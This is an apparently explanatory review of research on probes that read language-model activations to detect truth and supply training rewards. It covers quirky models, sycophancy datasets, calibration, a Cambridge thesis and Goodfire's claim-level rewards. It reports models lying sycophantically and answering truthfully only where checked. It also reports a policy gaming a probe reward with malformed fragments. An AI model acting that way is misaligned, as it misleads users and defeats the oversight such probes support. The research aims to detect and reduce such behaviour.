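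More flexible probes do not always perform better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compared attention probes with plain averaging, using a representation of activations that several models could share. The attention probes did consistently worse, especially on long responses, although the two methods performed similarly on one model's ordinary activations. Srey and colleagues found that small neural networks generally transferred worse to new datasets than linear probes.

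### Quirky models

How useful a supervised probe is as a reward depends on whether it works on answers that people can't check, after being fitted to answers they can. Researchers can't test this directly because they don't know which of the uncheckable answers are correct. But they can take questions with known answers, fit the probe only to the easy ones and test it on the hard ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) combined this with a second difficulty, that a model may answer truthfully where people check and untruthfully elsewhere. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. As in the VINC tests, the models answered correctly for "Alice" and made systematic errors for "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is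 one too high, as in 41 + 25 = 76.

The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, always with Alice's name, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. In the training examples, the model calls a statement true exactly when it is true, so a probe could learn to detect either the truth or what the model will say, much as the SmartVault's reporter could become a translator or a simulator. The researchers can tell which one a probe learned only by testing it on Bob's questions.

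They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers with Alice's name. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

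| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference in means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| CCS | 54% |
| Top principal component | 54% |

Without the restriction to easy training questions and hard test questions, the best probe recovered 89%.

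When the researchers fitted the unsupervised methods to all the data, including Bob's hard questions, CCS fell to 15% and the principal component method to 36%, even though being able to train on hard questions should have been an advantage of these methods.

Supervised probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt. Probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead, and so repeated Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one. Choosing a layer this way requires only Alice's questions.

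A supervised probe's results on Alice's easy questions did not reliably predict its results on Bob's hard ones, though they did for CCS and the principal component method. This is a drawback of using supervised probes as rewards, because developers would see results only on questions they could check.

The researchers also tried detecting when a model was answering unusually. They recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. A training system could withhold the probe's reward in flagged cases.

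These results are encouraging, but the models were unusually favourable to probes. Their training included correct answers with Alice's name, which nobody could provide for questions that people can't check. Most of the fine-tuning also changed the models only slightly. When fine-tuning adjusted all the weights, the share recovered by difference in means fell from 68% to 57%.

### Truth directions in different models

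A probe can transfer between kinds of statement only if the model represents truth similarly in each. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether all models do this by training four types of probe on ordinary statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and testing them on negated statements about the same facts.

The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five for Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. For the stronger models, the type of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that the failures on negation reported by Levinstein and Herrmann had more to do with the models than with the probes.

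The test for success was lenient, however, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of that model's instruction-tuned version. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe fitted to statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost every negated statement. At layer 12, the direction that reverses under negation was still about as strong as the one that does not. By the middle layers, the problem had disappeared.

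Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements transferred well to questions. They tested the probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using trivia questions and MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. These probes generally ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself, which suggests that clean labels on easy facts can sometimes be more useful than labels on the questions of interest. Wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt had almost no effect.

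Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. Without filtering, 55.3% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right. Out of 1,000 answers, it would therefore reject about 160 wrong ones and 40 right ones, but accept about 290 wrong ones, nearly two thirds of all the wrong answers. Bao and colleagues add that their probes probably detect an overlap between truth and what people widely believe.

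#### Statements that take several steps to check

A question can be hard because few people know the answer or because finding it takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues studied the second kind, using facts the model already knew. One set of statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Others contained sums with one, two or three operations. The probes read the activations at the end of the statement, so the model could not write out its working.

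Probes trained on simple facts did well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly on counting. Training on a harder task did not solve the problem. A probe trained on statements that count two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction.

The activations contained less information about whether calculations with three arithmetic operations were correct. Even a probe trained on such calculations reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the calculation was correct. More labels of the same kind might help with the longer lists of cities, but they can't supply information that is missing from the activations. The study covered models with up to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may handle calculations with more steps.

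### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They assembled true and false examples of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a = c |
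| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the others, and most also transferred to at least some older tests of deception. But on two new datasets of lies, probes trained on these kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The first dataset contained sycophantic lies. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions with a biography of a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the expert favoured a different answer and the model switched to it. For comparison, they used cases where the expert favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agreed with the expert in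 both kinds of case, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

This failure is serious when a probe is used as a reward, because training on evaluators' preferences can teach models to flatter. A probe trained on ordinary facts might not detect when a model has abandoned its own answer to please someone.

In the "expectation-inverted" dataset, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled those honest and labelled true statements as lies. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, and one that perfectly tracked whether the model met the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1. The actual probes did neither, with an AUROC of 0.55. Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of the reward, because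 someone who wants every statement to be literally true would not want a probe that succeeds on these labels.

#### Training on everything together

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. This shows that one direction can work for all the datasets, even though training on one kind of truth does not find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain a spectrum of truth directions, from ones that work for every kind of statement to ones that work for only one kind.

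The combined probe had already seen examples of every kind it was tested on, so its success is not evidence that it would catch a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues recommend the most varied training data possible, but warn that it can never cover everything. Variety may not help if none of the data resembles the target. Canavan and colleagues trained their easy-to-hard probe on comparisons between numbers, and in preliminary tests on maths problems, adding other sets of simple facts to the training data made little difference.

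Ying and colleagues could explain almost exactly which probes would transfer. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they calculated

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the weights. But one of the two probes has to come from the test domain, and fitting it requires labels there. The formula therefore cannot predict transfer to questions that nobody can label.

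Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant, seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected them with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Scoring with the pretrained model might therefore help, though an AUROC of 0.74 is still weak.

A direction that classifies well may also have little to do with how the model chooses its answers. The researchers shifted the 8B model's activations along different directions and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they suggest that the most widely applicable probe may not detect the information the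 model uses to answer.

### Calibration

If a probe is calibrated, 80% of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · |accuracy − average score|

Suppose 60% of answers have an average score of 0.8 and are right 70% of the time, while the rest average 0.3 and are right 35% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.08.

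A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every true answer 0.51 and every false one 0.49, its AUROC is a perfect 1 but its ECE is 0.49. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, worked examples in the prompt generally improved the ranking but clearly improved calibration for only one type of probe on one dataset.

Distorting a probe's scores changes the rewards even if the ranking stays the same. Cubing every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but scores of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.73 and 0.22. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would then multiply the odds of the better answer by about 170 instead of 20.

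Calibration also matters when the reward includes something other than the probe's score. Suppose a policy receives a reward of 0.5 for admitting that it does not know, and a reward equal to the probe's score for answering. If the probe is calibrated, the policy does best to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the probe gives 0.7 to answers that are right 40% of the time, the policy will learn to give those answers instead of admitting that it does not know.

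One way to encourage calibration is to train the probe with the Brier loss, (q − y)², where q is the probe's score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the loss with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the loss is lowest when q equals p. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's stated confidence by adding a Brier term to a reward for correct answers.

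Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, used the Brier loss to train probes that predict whether a language model's verdict on two responses is correct. They compared the probes with the confidence that the judging model stated in words. For Llama 70B as the judge, the ECE was as follows:

| Test data | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark as the training data | 0.131 | 0.025 |
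| JudgeBench (new) | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench (new and easier) | 0.045 | 0.067 |

The probe's error roughly tripled on new data. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the result on RewardBench to the probe's cautious estimates. The judging model was right so often there that its overconfidence did little harm. Recalibrating a probe for new questions requires some labelled answers to them, which are hard to get for the questions where a probe would be most useful.

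Xie and colleagues nonetheless trained a policy using the probabilities from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model directly as rewards. The policy's average score on criteria for answering science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. When the rewards came from an 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts instead, the score rose only to 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, suggests using log-odds instead of probabilities because log-odds keep more range for training. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds differ by 2.3. However, the average reward then no longer corresponds to a share of correct answers.

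A probe's calibration holds only for the mix of answers used to test it. Suppose 100 answers each score 0.8, and the 20 that are wrong share a style that the probe overrates. If training makes that style more common, the scores can stay at 0.8 while accuracy falls.

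## Turning a probe into a reward model: the Cambridge experiment

In his University of Cambridge master's thesis, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models*, Macijauskas (2023) used a probe's score as the reward for training a chatbot. He wanted to make models more truthful with as few human labels as possible. Training worked only after he replaced unsupervised probes with supervised ones. The experiment is therefore evidence that a probe can supply a usable reward, but not that it can do so without labels. Larger experiments have followed, but few of the reports on them describe failed runs in as much detail.

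The thesis defines "truthfulness" narrowly, as giving correct answers to yes-or-no questions from chosen datasets. Its main results are on QNLI, a dataset from the language benchmark *GLUE* (2018). The task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. For example, the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" contains the answer to "When did the bridge open?" but not to "Who designed the bridge?"

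### From an answer to a reward

The probes in the thesis compare the two texts of a contrast pair, but a policy gives only one answer at a time. Macijauskas therefore made the contrast pair from a second question, which asks whether the policy's answer is truthful. Suppose the policy reads the sentence about the bridge and the question about its opening date, and answers "Yes". The system then calculates the reward in four steps:

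1. Put the policy's prompt and its answer into a template that asks whether the enclosed text is truthful.
2. Write out the result twice, once ending in "yes" (x⁺) and once ending in "no" (x⁻).
3. Run both texts through a scorer model and record the activation at the last token of each, emb(x⁺) and emb(x⁻).
4. Subtract one activation from the other, multiply by the probe's weights w and apply the logistic function:

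reward = σ(w · (emb(x⁺) − emb(x⁻)))

If w · emb(x⁺) is 1.2 and w · emb(x⁻) is −0.8, the difference is 2.0 and the reward is σ(2.0) = 0.88.

The formula resembles the one for preference training, σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), but it compares two verdicts on one answer instead of two answers. Unlike a preference reward, the resulting score therefore has a fixed midpoint of 0.5, where the probe rates both verdicts equally.

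If the policy answers "No" instead, the system computes the reward from a different text, so the two rewards need not add up to 1. The system could give 0.88 to "Yes" and 0.60 to "No". Training would then favour "Yes" because its reward is 0.28 higher, even though the probe rates both answers as probably truthful.

The scorer was UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model separate from the policy. Macijauskas chose this model family because CCS had worked best on its predecessor, UnifiedQA. He used the 3-billion-parameter version for training because the 11-billion-parameter version took too much memory. The scorer's weights stayed fixed throughout.

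### How good the probes were

To fit the probes, Macijauskas turned labelled examples from nine of the ten original CCS datasets into true and false statements. For a film review, he added a sentence such as "This movie review is positive" and flipped the label at random so that about half the statements were false. He then put each statement into the truthfulness template.

He compared VINC, which EleutherAI was still developing, with logistic regression on the difference between the two activations. VINC did about as well as CCS in preliminary tests and was faster to fit. Mallen and colleagues later found that logistic regression on contrast pairs, a supervised method, worked best on their quirky models.

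The table shows the AUROC on the film reviews (IMDB) and on QNLI, with 10,000 training examples for each probe:

| Scorer's parameters | VINC, IMDB | Logistic regression, IMDB | VINC, QNLI | Logistic regression, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.524 | 0.598 | 0.524 | 0.691 |
| 220 million | 0.524 | 0.839 | 0.556 | 0.797 |
| 770 million | 0.636 | 0.942 | 0.557 | 0.883 |
| 3 billion | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.536 | 0.940 |
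| 11 billion | 0.815 | 0.966 | 0.582 | 0.962 |

Larger scorers generally helped both methods, but on QNLI they helped the supervised probe far more. With the 3-billion-parameter scorer, VINC's AUROC was 0.536, barely better than guessing, while logistic regression reached 0.940, so VINC failed to extract information that the scorer's activations contained.

The truthfulness template may be part of the reason. When Macijauskas used QNLI's ordinary wording with the largest scorer, an unsupervised probe (apparently VINC) reached 0.918, compared with 0.582 in the table. With the template, the scorer has to judge a judgement, and each text contains an inserted answer that is "Yes" or "No" at random. An unsupervised probe could sort the texts by this inserted word, as other probes separated "banana" from "shed". The two results also used different amounts of training data, and VINC got worse with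 more data, so the template may not explain the whole drop.

More labels seemed to help the supervised probe. In an earlier test with 1,500 examples and different prompts, it reached only 0.807 on QNLI with the same 3-billion-parameter scorer. On the original version of QNLI, its performance levelled off at about 10,000 examples.

These AUROC figures are slightly inflated because Macijauskas chose the layer that did best on the test questions. He also read activations from the scorer's decoder, since they gave a higher AUROC than the encoder's on most datasets. However, when Burns and colleagues put absurd answers into UnifiedQA's prompts, CCS lost accuracy with the decoder's activations but not with the encoder's. A test on ordinary questions would not reveal such a weakness, but a policy in training might exploit it.

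### Higher rewards without better answers

The first policy was GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training. Macijauskas trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The best runs gave these results:

| Training questions | Probe | Average reward, before → after | Accuracy on IMDB, before → after |
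|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets combined | VINC | 0.451 → 0.491 | – |
| IMDB | VINC | 0.466 → 0.540 | 52.9% → 53.8% |
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 0.515 → over 0.625 | 52.9% → 51.8% |

The supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.969 on this dataset and produced the largest rise in reward, but the policy's accuracy fell by about a percentage point, to nearly chance level (50%).

When asked whether a review was positive or negative, GPT-2 XL mostly wrote fragments such as "Sparse arrays" or a string of line breaks instead of answering. The probe's training examples all contained proper answers, so its scores for these fragments were meaningless. Macijauskas suggests that the supervised probe did more harm because it gave the fragments scores closer to 0 or 1, which reinforced some of them more strongly. A probe's AUROC on well-formed answers is therefore weak evidence of its value as a reward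 for a policy that can write anything.

### Malformed answers

Macijauskas then switched to two versions of Vicuna, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Version 1.3 was built on Meta's LLaMA and version 1.5 on Llama 2, and both versions were fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT. He chose QNLI because Vicuna already did well on several of the other datasets, which left little to improve.

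With a detailed prompt, Vicuna answered "Yes" or "No" most of the time. In a sample of 2,048 questions, the supervised probe gave most correct answers a reward near 1 and most wrong ones a reward near 0. But when Vicuna wrote something else, the reward could be very low or very high. Some runs became unstable as the policy produced more and more of these answers.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the policy is right 58% of the time, and the probe gives 0.95 to right answers and 0.05 to wrong ones. Its average reward for answering properly is

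0.58 · 0.95 + 0.42 · 0.05 ≈ 0.57

If some malformed answer happens to earn 0.7, the policy can raise its average reward by giving that answer every time, without learning anything about the questions.

The solution was a fixed reward of −1 for any malformed answer. The training code in Macijauskas's blog post *Eliciting latent knowledge from language reward models* (2023) strips punctuation and spaces from the end of the response and checks whether "Yes" or "No" remains. If not, it replaces the probe's score with −1. A malformed answer then scores lower than a wrong one, which gets about 0. With the starting KL coefficient of 0.2, this difference of 1 would cut the optimal policy's odds of giving a malformed answer rather than a wrong one by a factor of e⁵, or about 150.

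This made training much more stable, but it works only because there are two acceptable answers and a program can recognise them. When a policy writes a paragraph, there is no list of acceptable answers to check against, so the probe itself has to handle unfamiliar text.

### Runs that collapsed

Even with the penalty, no run got through all of the roughly 95,000 questions set aside for reinforcement learning. Macijauskas used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. At some point these weights turned into invalid numbers, the policy wrote nonsense and the reward fell to −1.

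Lower learning rates slowed progress without reliably preventing the collapse. Smaller batches delayed the collapse. Macijauskas had started with 128 questions on each of eight processors, or 1,024 per update, and reduced this to 128 per update. Limiting Vicuna to one new token made the weights invalid after the first update, for reasons he couldn't identify, so he allowed two tokens and removed any extra space or punctuation.

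The Vicuna results come from the last checkpoints saved before the collapse. They came after 32 updates (4,096 questions) for version 1.3 and after 64 updates (8,192 questions) for version 1.5. Training took one to two hours. These runs don't show whether longer training would have increased the gains or turned up new ways to get a high reward.

### What improved

The reward peaked at about 0.8 for both models. Accuracy changed as follows:

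| Test | Vicuna 1.3, before → after | Vicuna 1.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI, same prompt as in training | 58.3% → 81.2% | 69.0% → 87.0% |
| QNLI, standard prompt | 55.8% → 60.3% | 68.5% → 70.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 47.0% → 48.6% | 49.9% → 51.4% |
| ARC (science exam questions) | 50.9% → 51.4% | 53.5% → 53.9% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 77.6% → 77.8% | 77.2% → 77.2% |
| MMLU | 48.1% → 48.3% | 51.1% → 51.3% |

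The gains with the training prompt are large, at 22.9 and 18.0 percentage points. The policy had not seen these test questions in training, so it had learned something that applied to new ones.

With the standard prompt, however, the gains shrank to 4.5 and 2.0 points. The task and dataset were the same for both prompts. If training had made Vicuna generally more likely to report its latent knowledge, most of the improvement should have remained when the wording changed. Macijauskas lists this sensitivity to prompts among the limitations.

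Macijauskas also suggests that the gains on TruthfulQA, of 1.6 and 1.5 points, show that the models became more broadly truthful. That is possible, and the similar gains in the two models make chance a less likely explanation. But TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so 1.6 points is only about 13 questions, and the thesis reports only the best run for each model. It also has no control, such as a model trained to give correct QNLI answers without a probe. If that model gained just as much on TruthfulQA, the gains could not be credited to the probe in particular. In the blog post, he grants that many people would not consider TruthfulQA a very good measure of how often a model makes things up.

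Brief training on one-word answers did no visible damage to performance on the other benchmarks, though damage was unlikely after so few updates to so few weights.

### Labels passed on through the probe

The figure of 8,192 questions leaves out most of the human input. Before reinforcement learning began, the supervised probe had learned from 10,000 QNLI examples with correct labels. The policy then trained on other questions from the same dataset, with rewards from that probe. It may therefore have improved only because it learned indirectly from those 10,000 labels.

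The thesis doesn't report the obvious check, which is to fine-tune Vicuna directly on the same 10,000 labels and compare the results. The closest available comparison is in *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which Somayajula, Hu and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on QNLI. They tried both direct fine-tuning on the labels and PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one.

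| Model | Source of training signal | QNLI before | QNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B 1.3 | Supervised probe | 58.3% | 81.2% |
| Vicuna 7B 1.5 | Supervised probe | 69.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Labels, with PPO | 58.5% | 93.2% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Labels, with direct fine-tuning | 58.5% | 93.6% |

The models, prompts and amounts of training differ, so the gap of six points or more does not measure how much the probe lowered performance. But the comparison gives no reason to think that using a probe is better than using the labels directly. PPO itself did not help on QNLI either, although it beat direct fine-tuning by an average of 6.3 points across the whole GLUE benchmark.

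There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that training through a reward model helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the data processing inequality, which implies that processing a set of labels cannot add information about what the labellers judged. A reward model fitted to the labels can at best preserve that information, and using it to score more answers sampled from the policy adds none. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model leads to the same policy as training directly on the preferences. One of these conditions is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

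In practice, training through a reward model often does help. In their experiments on summarising text, it beat direct training by 10 to 12 percentage points in how often a judge preferred the summaries. Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then finds summaries that the reward model rates highly.

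They tested this by shortening the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. The advantage shrank to about 1 point. A QNLI answer is one of two words, so anyone who can judge whether "Yes" is right already knows which word to write. By this argument, the Cambridge experiment used a task on which a reward model should offer little or no advantage.

The argument is incomplete because the probe reads the activations of another model, UnifiedQA-v2, whose own training means the reward can contain information that is not in the 10,000 labels. But much of that training also consisted of human labels. Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) trained the model on 20 question-answering datasets, including SQuAD 1.1, from which QNLI was derived, and SQuAD 2, which adds questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. The scorer had therefore already been trained on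 something very close to the QNLI task.

Macijauskas knew of the overlap and tested on questions that the scorer had not seen, which rules out memorised answers in the test results. But the questions used for reinforcement learning probably came from passages in the scorer's training data, which would have made its rewards more reliable than on new material. Someone who wants a reward for questions without an answer key would not have this advantage.

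Labels also influenced the policy indirectly, through Vicuna's earlier training on ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI had used human preferences to train ChatGPT. Macijauskas relied on Vicuna's training because he could not easily get models such as the original LLaMA to answer in the required format.

He openly relied on labels, arguing that supervised probes would show whether this kind of reward could work at all, and that VINC needed some labels anyway to identify the "true" end of its scale. A better unsupervised probe could later replace the supervised one without changes to the rest of the system. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues still found no unsupervised method that was reliable on realistic data.

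A stronger test would fit the probe to labels from other tasks, such as film reviews and science questions, and use it to reward answers on QNLI. The baseline would be a model fine-tuned directly on those labels. If the policy trained with the probe's rewards did better on QNLI, the scorer's activations would have contributed something that fine-tuning on the labels alone could not.

### What the reward measured

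QNLI tests whether a sentence contains an answer to a question, regardless of whether the sentence is true. The sentence "The Normans invaded England in 1166" contains an answer to "When did the Normans invade England?", so the correct response is "Yes", even though the invasion was in 1066. A policy can become excellent at this task without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Although the template includes a question about whether the text is truthful, the probe learns from the labels to detect whether the "Yes" or "No" is correct.

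The experiment also rewarded Vicuna for agreeing with information in another model's activations. If the scorer's activations indicate "Yes" and Vicuna's own indicate "No", training pushes Vicuna to say "Yes". This can make the answer more accurate if the scorer is right, but it does not make Vicuna more honest.

Using a separate scorer has an advantage over probing the policy's own activations, because the policy cannot raise its reward by changing how the scorer represents a given text. The policy can still find texts that the scorer misjudges, as GPT-2 XL did.

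Macijauskas could have checked whether Vicuna already had the information by fitting a probe to its activations before reinforcement learning. If the probe had reached about 87% on QNLI, training might have brought out knowledge that was missing from Vicuna's answers. If it had reached only 60%, Vicuna would more likely have learned a new skill from the scorer. Somayajula and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 2's accuracy only from 58.5% to 60.7%, so the poor starting score was probably not just a misunderstanding of the task. Both explanations remain possible, because a model's activations can hold information that a few examples don't bring out.

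## Rewarding long answers claim by claim

The Cambridge policy answered only "Yes" or "No", so one score could cover the whole answer. A long answer can contain 60 or more claims, most of them true, and a single score would not show the policy which ones to change. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the policy claim by claim. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the policy must maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes score the result, so the reward applies to the policy's repairs and not to its original answer.

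The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and tested it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion parameters. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of the reduction requires running the probes while the model writes.

### Labels from Gemini

The probes learned from the judgements of a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers collected these judgements in five steps:

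1. Gemma answered about 21,000 questions from LongFact++, a set of prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. It answered each question four times, with an added instruction to give detailed, fact-filled responses.
2. Gemini listed the checkable claims in each answer, such as names, dates, numbers and citations.
3. Gemini checked every claim twice with a web search and labelled it supported or unsupported. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided.
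4. Gemma received each unsupported claim in a separate prompt, which said that a "student" had written the answer and a grader had flagged the claim. It chose to maintain, retract or correct the claim and wrote a short continuation of the answer.
5. Gemini, again with web search, graded the retractions and corrections.

This produced labels for almost 5 million claims. The average answer had 65 claims, of which Gemini labeled 42 as supported and 15 as unsupported, and left 8 undecided.

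Untrained Gemma was bad at repairing its mistakes. It tried to correct 48% of the unsupported claims, but only 15% of those corrections succeeded. It retracted another 13%, and 69% of those retractions succeeded. It maintained the remaining 39%.

A retraction is easier than a successful correction because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In one test answer, the trained policy wrote that in 2005 the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business. It then added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in that year and advised the reader to check. Gemini accepted the retraction because the Commission actually blocked the deal in 2019.

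### The four probes

The system has two probes for finding false claims and two for grading repairs:

| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right thing |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one |

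The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others are attention probes. Prasad and colleagues argue that such simple classifiers leave less room for exploitable errors than a full reward model. These probes are still much larger than the linear probes in most of the earlier experiments. The classification probe has roughly 16 million weights, while a linear probe on one of Gemma's layers would have about 4,000.

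On new answers from untrained Gemma, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. Gemma's activations therefore contain a lot of information about which of its claims are false. Some of this information may be general. Models often invent citations, for instance, so a probe could do fairly well by giving every citation a high score. A comparison with a classifier given only the text would help show how much the probe depends on what Gemma represents about the particular claim.

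*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web page on the project, suggests reasons why a model might state claims that its activations mark as doubtful. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts, because people also ask it for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, because facts are hard to check during training. The part of the model that checks facts may also have little influence on the part that writes the answer. Goodfire has not tested which of these explanations is right.

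### From probe scores to rewards

At each training step, the policy writes 512 answers, and the localisation and classification probes pick out claims with at least a 0.7 probability of being unsupported. The system selects about 1,000 of these claims and samples 32 repairs for each. As in GRPO, training reinforces the repairs that score above the average for their group.

The paper describes the reward as the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and substance. A frozen copy of Gemma gives these ratings in words. Since each rating is simply a pass or a fail, the ratings work mainly as conditions that a repair has to meet before the probe's score counts:

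| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Illegible, too long or wrongly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the "student" or the "grader" | 0 |
| Takes a different action from the one the policy announced | 0 |
| Acceptable correction | Correction probe's score, between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Acceptable retraction | 0.65 × (retraction probe's score − λ) |

For retractions, the system limits the value in brackets to between 0.1 and 0.95, then multiplies it by 0.65. A stricter check also caps the reward for a correction at 0.65 if the correction is much less specific than the original claim.

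The factor of 0.65 and the adjustable deduction λ are there because retractions are so much easier. Without them, the policy could earn high rewards by retracting everything. After each step, the system updates λ:

λ_new = λ + 0.2 · (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 70% of the acceptable repairs are retractions, λ rises by 0.06. A retraction with a probe score of 0.9 then earns 0.55 instead of 0.59. λ keeps rising until the policy makes about three corrections for every two retractions.

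The effect shows up in the results at different points in training. These figures are averages over three sets of test runs, without inserting the repairs into the answers:

| Training steps | False claims corrected | False claims retracted | True claims maintained after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

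The first two percentage columns count only successful repairs of false claims that the probes had detected. The policy quickly learned to retract claims, then more slowly learned to correct them as λ made retractions less rewarding.

The last column shows that when the probes flag a true claim by mistake, the trained policy almost never maintains it. This is unsurprising, because the published reward rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, while even a correction that the probe rates as hopeless receives 0.1. The reward probes were also trained only on repairs of unsupported claims, so their training data contained no examples of a policy "correcting" a true claim.

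One test answer included an example, apparently illustrating contract law, in which a man called Moreau refused to complete a statue because he was too busy. The policy interrupted this with a note that no sculptor named Antoine Moreau was known to have made such a statue. Gemini marked the note as an unnecessary change to a supported claim.

### A frozen copy as the scorer

All four probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma in its starting state. During training, the policy writes the text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes score the resulting activations. The policy can therefore change its reward only by writing different text, as in the Cambridge experiment.

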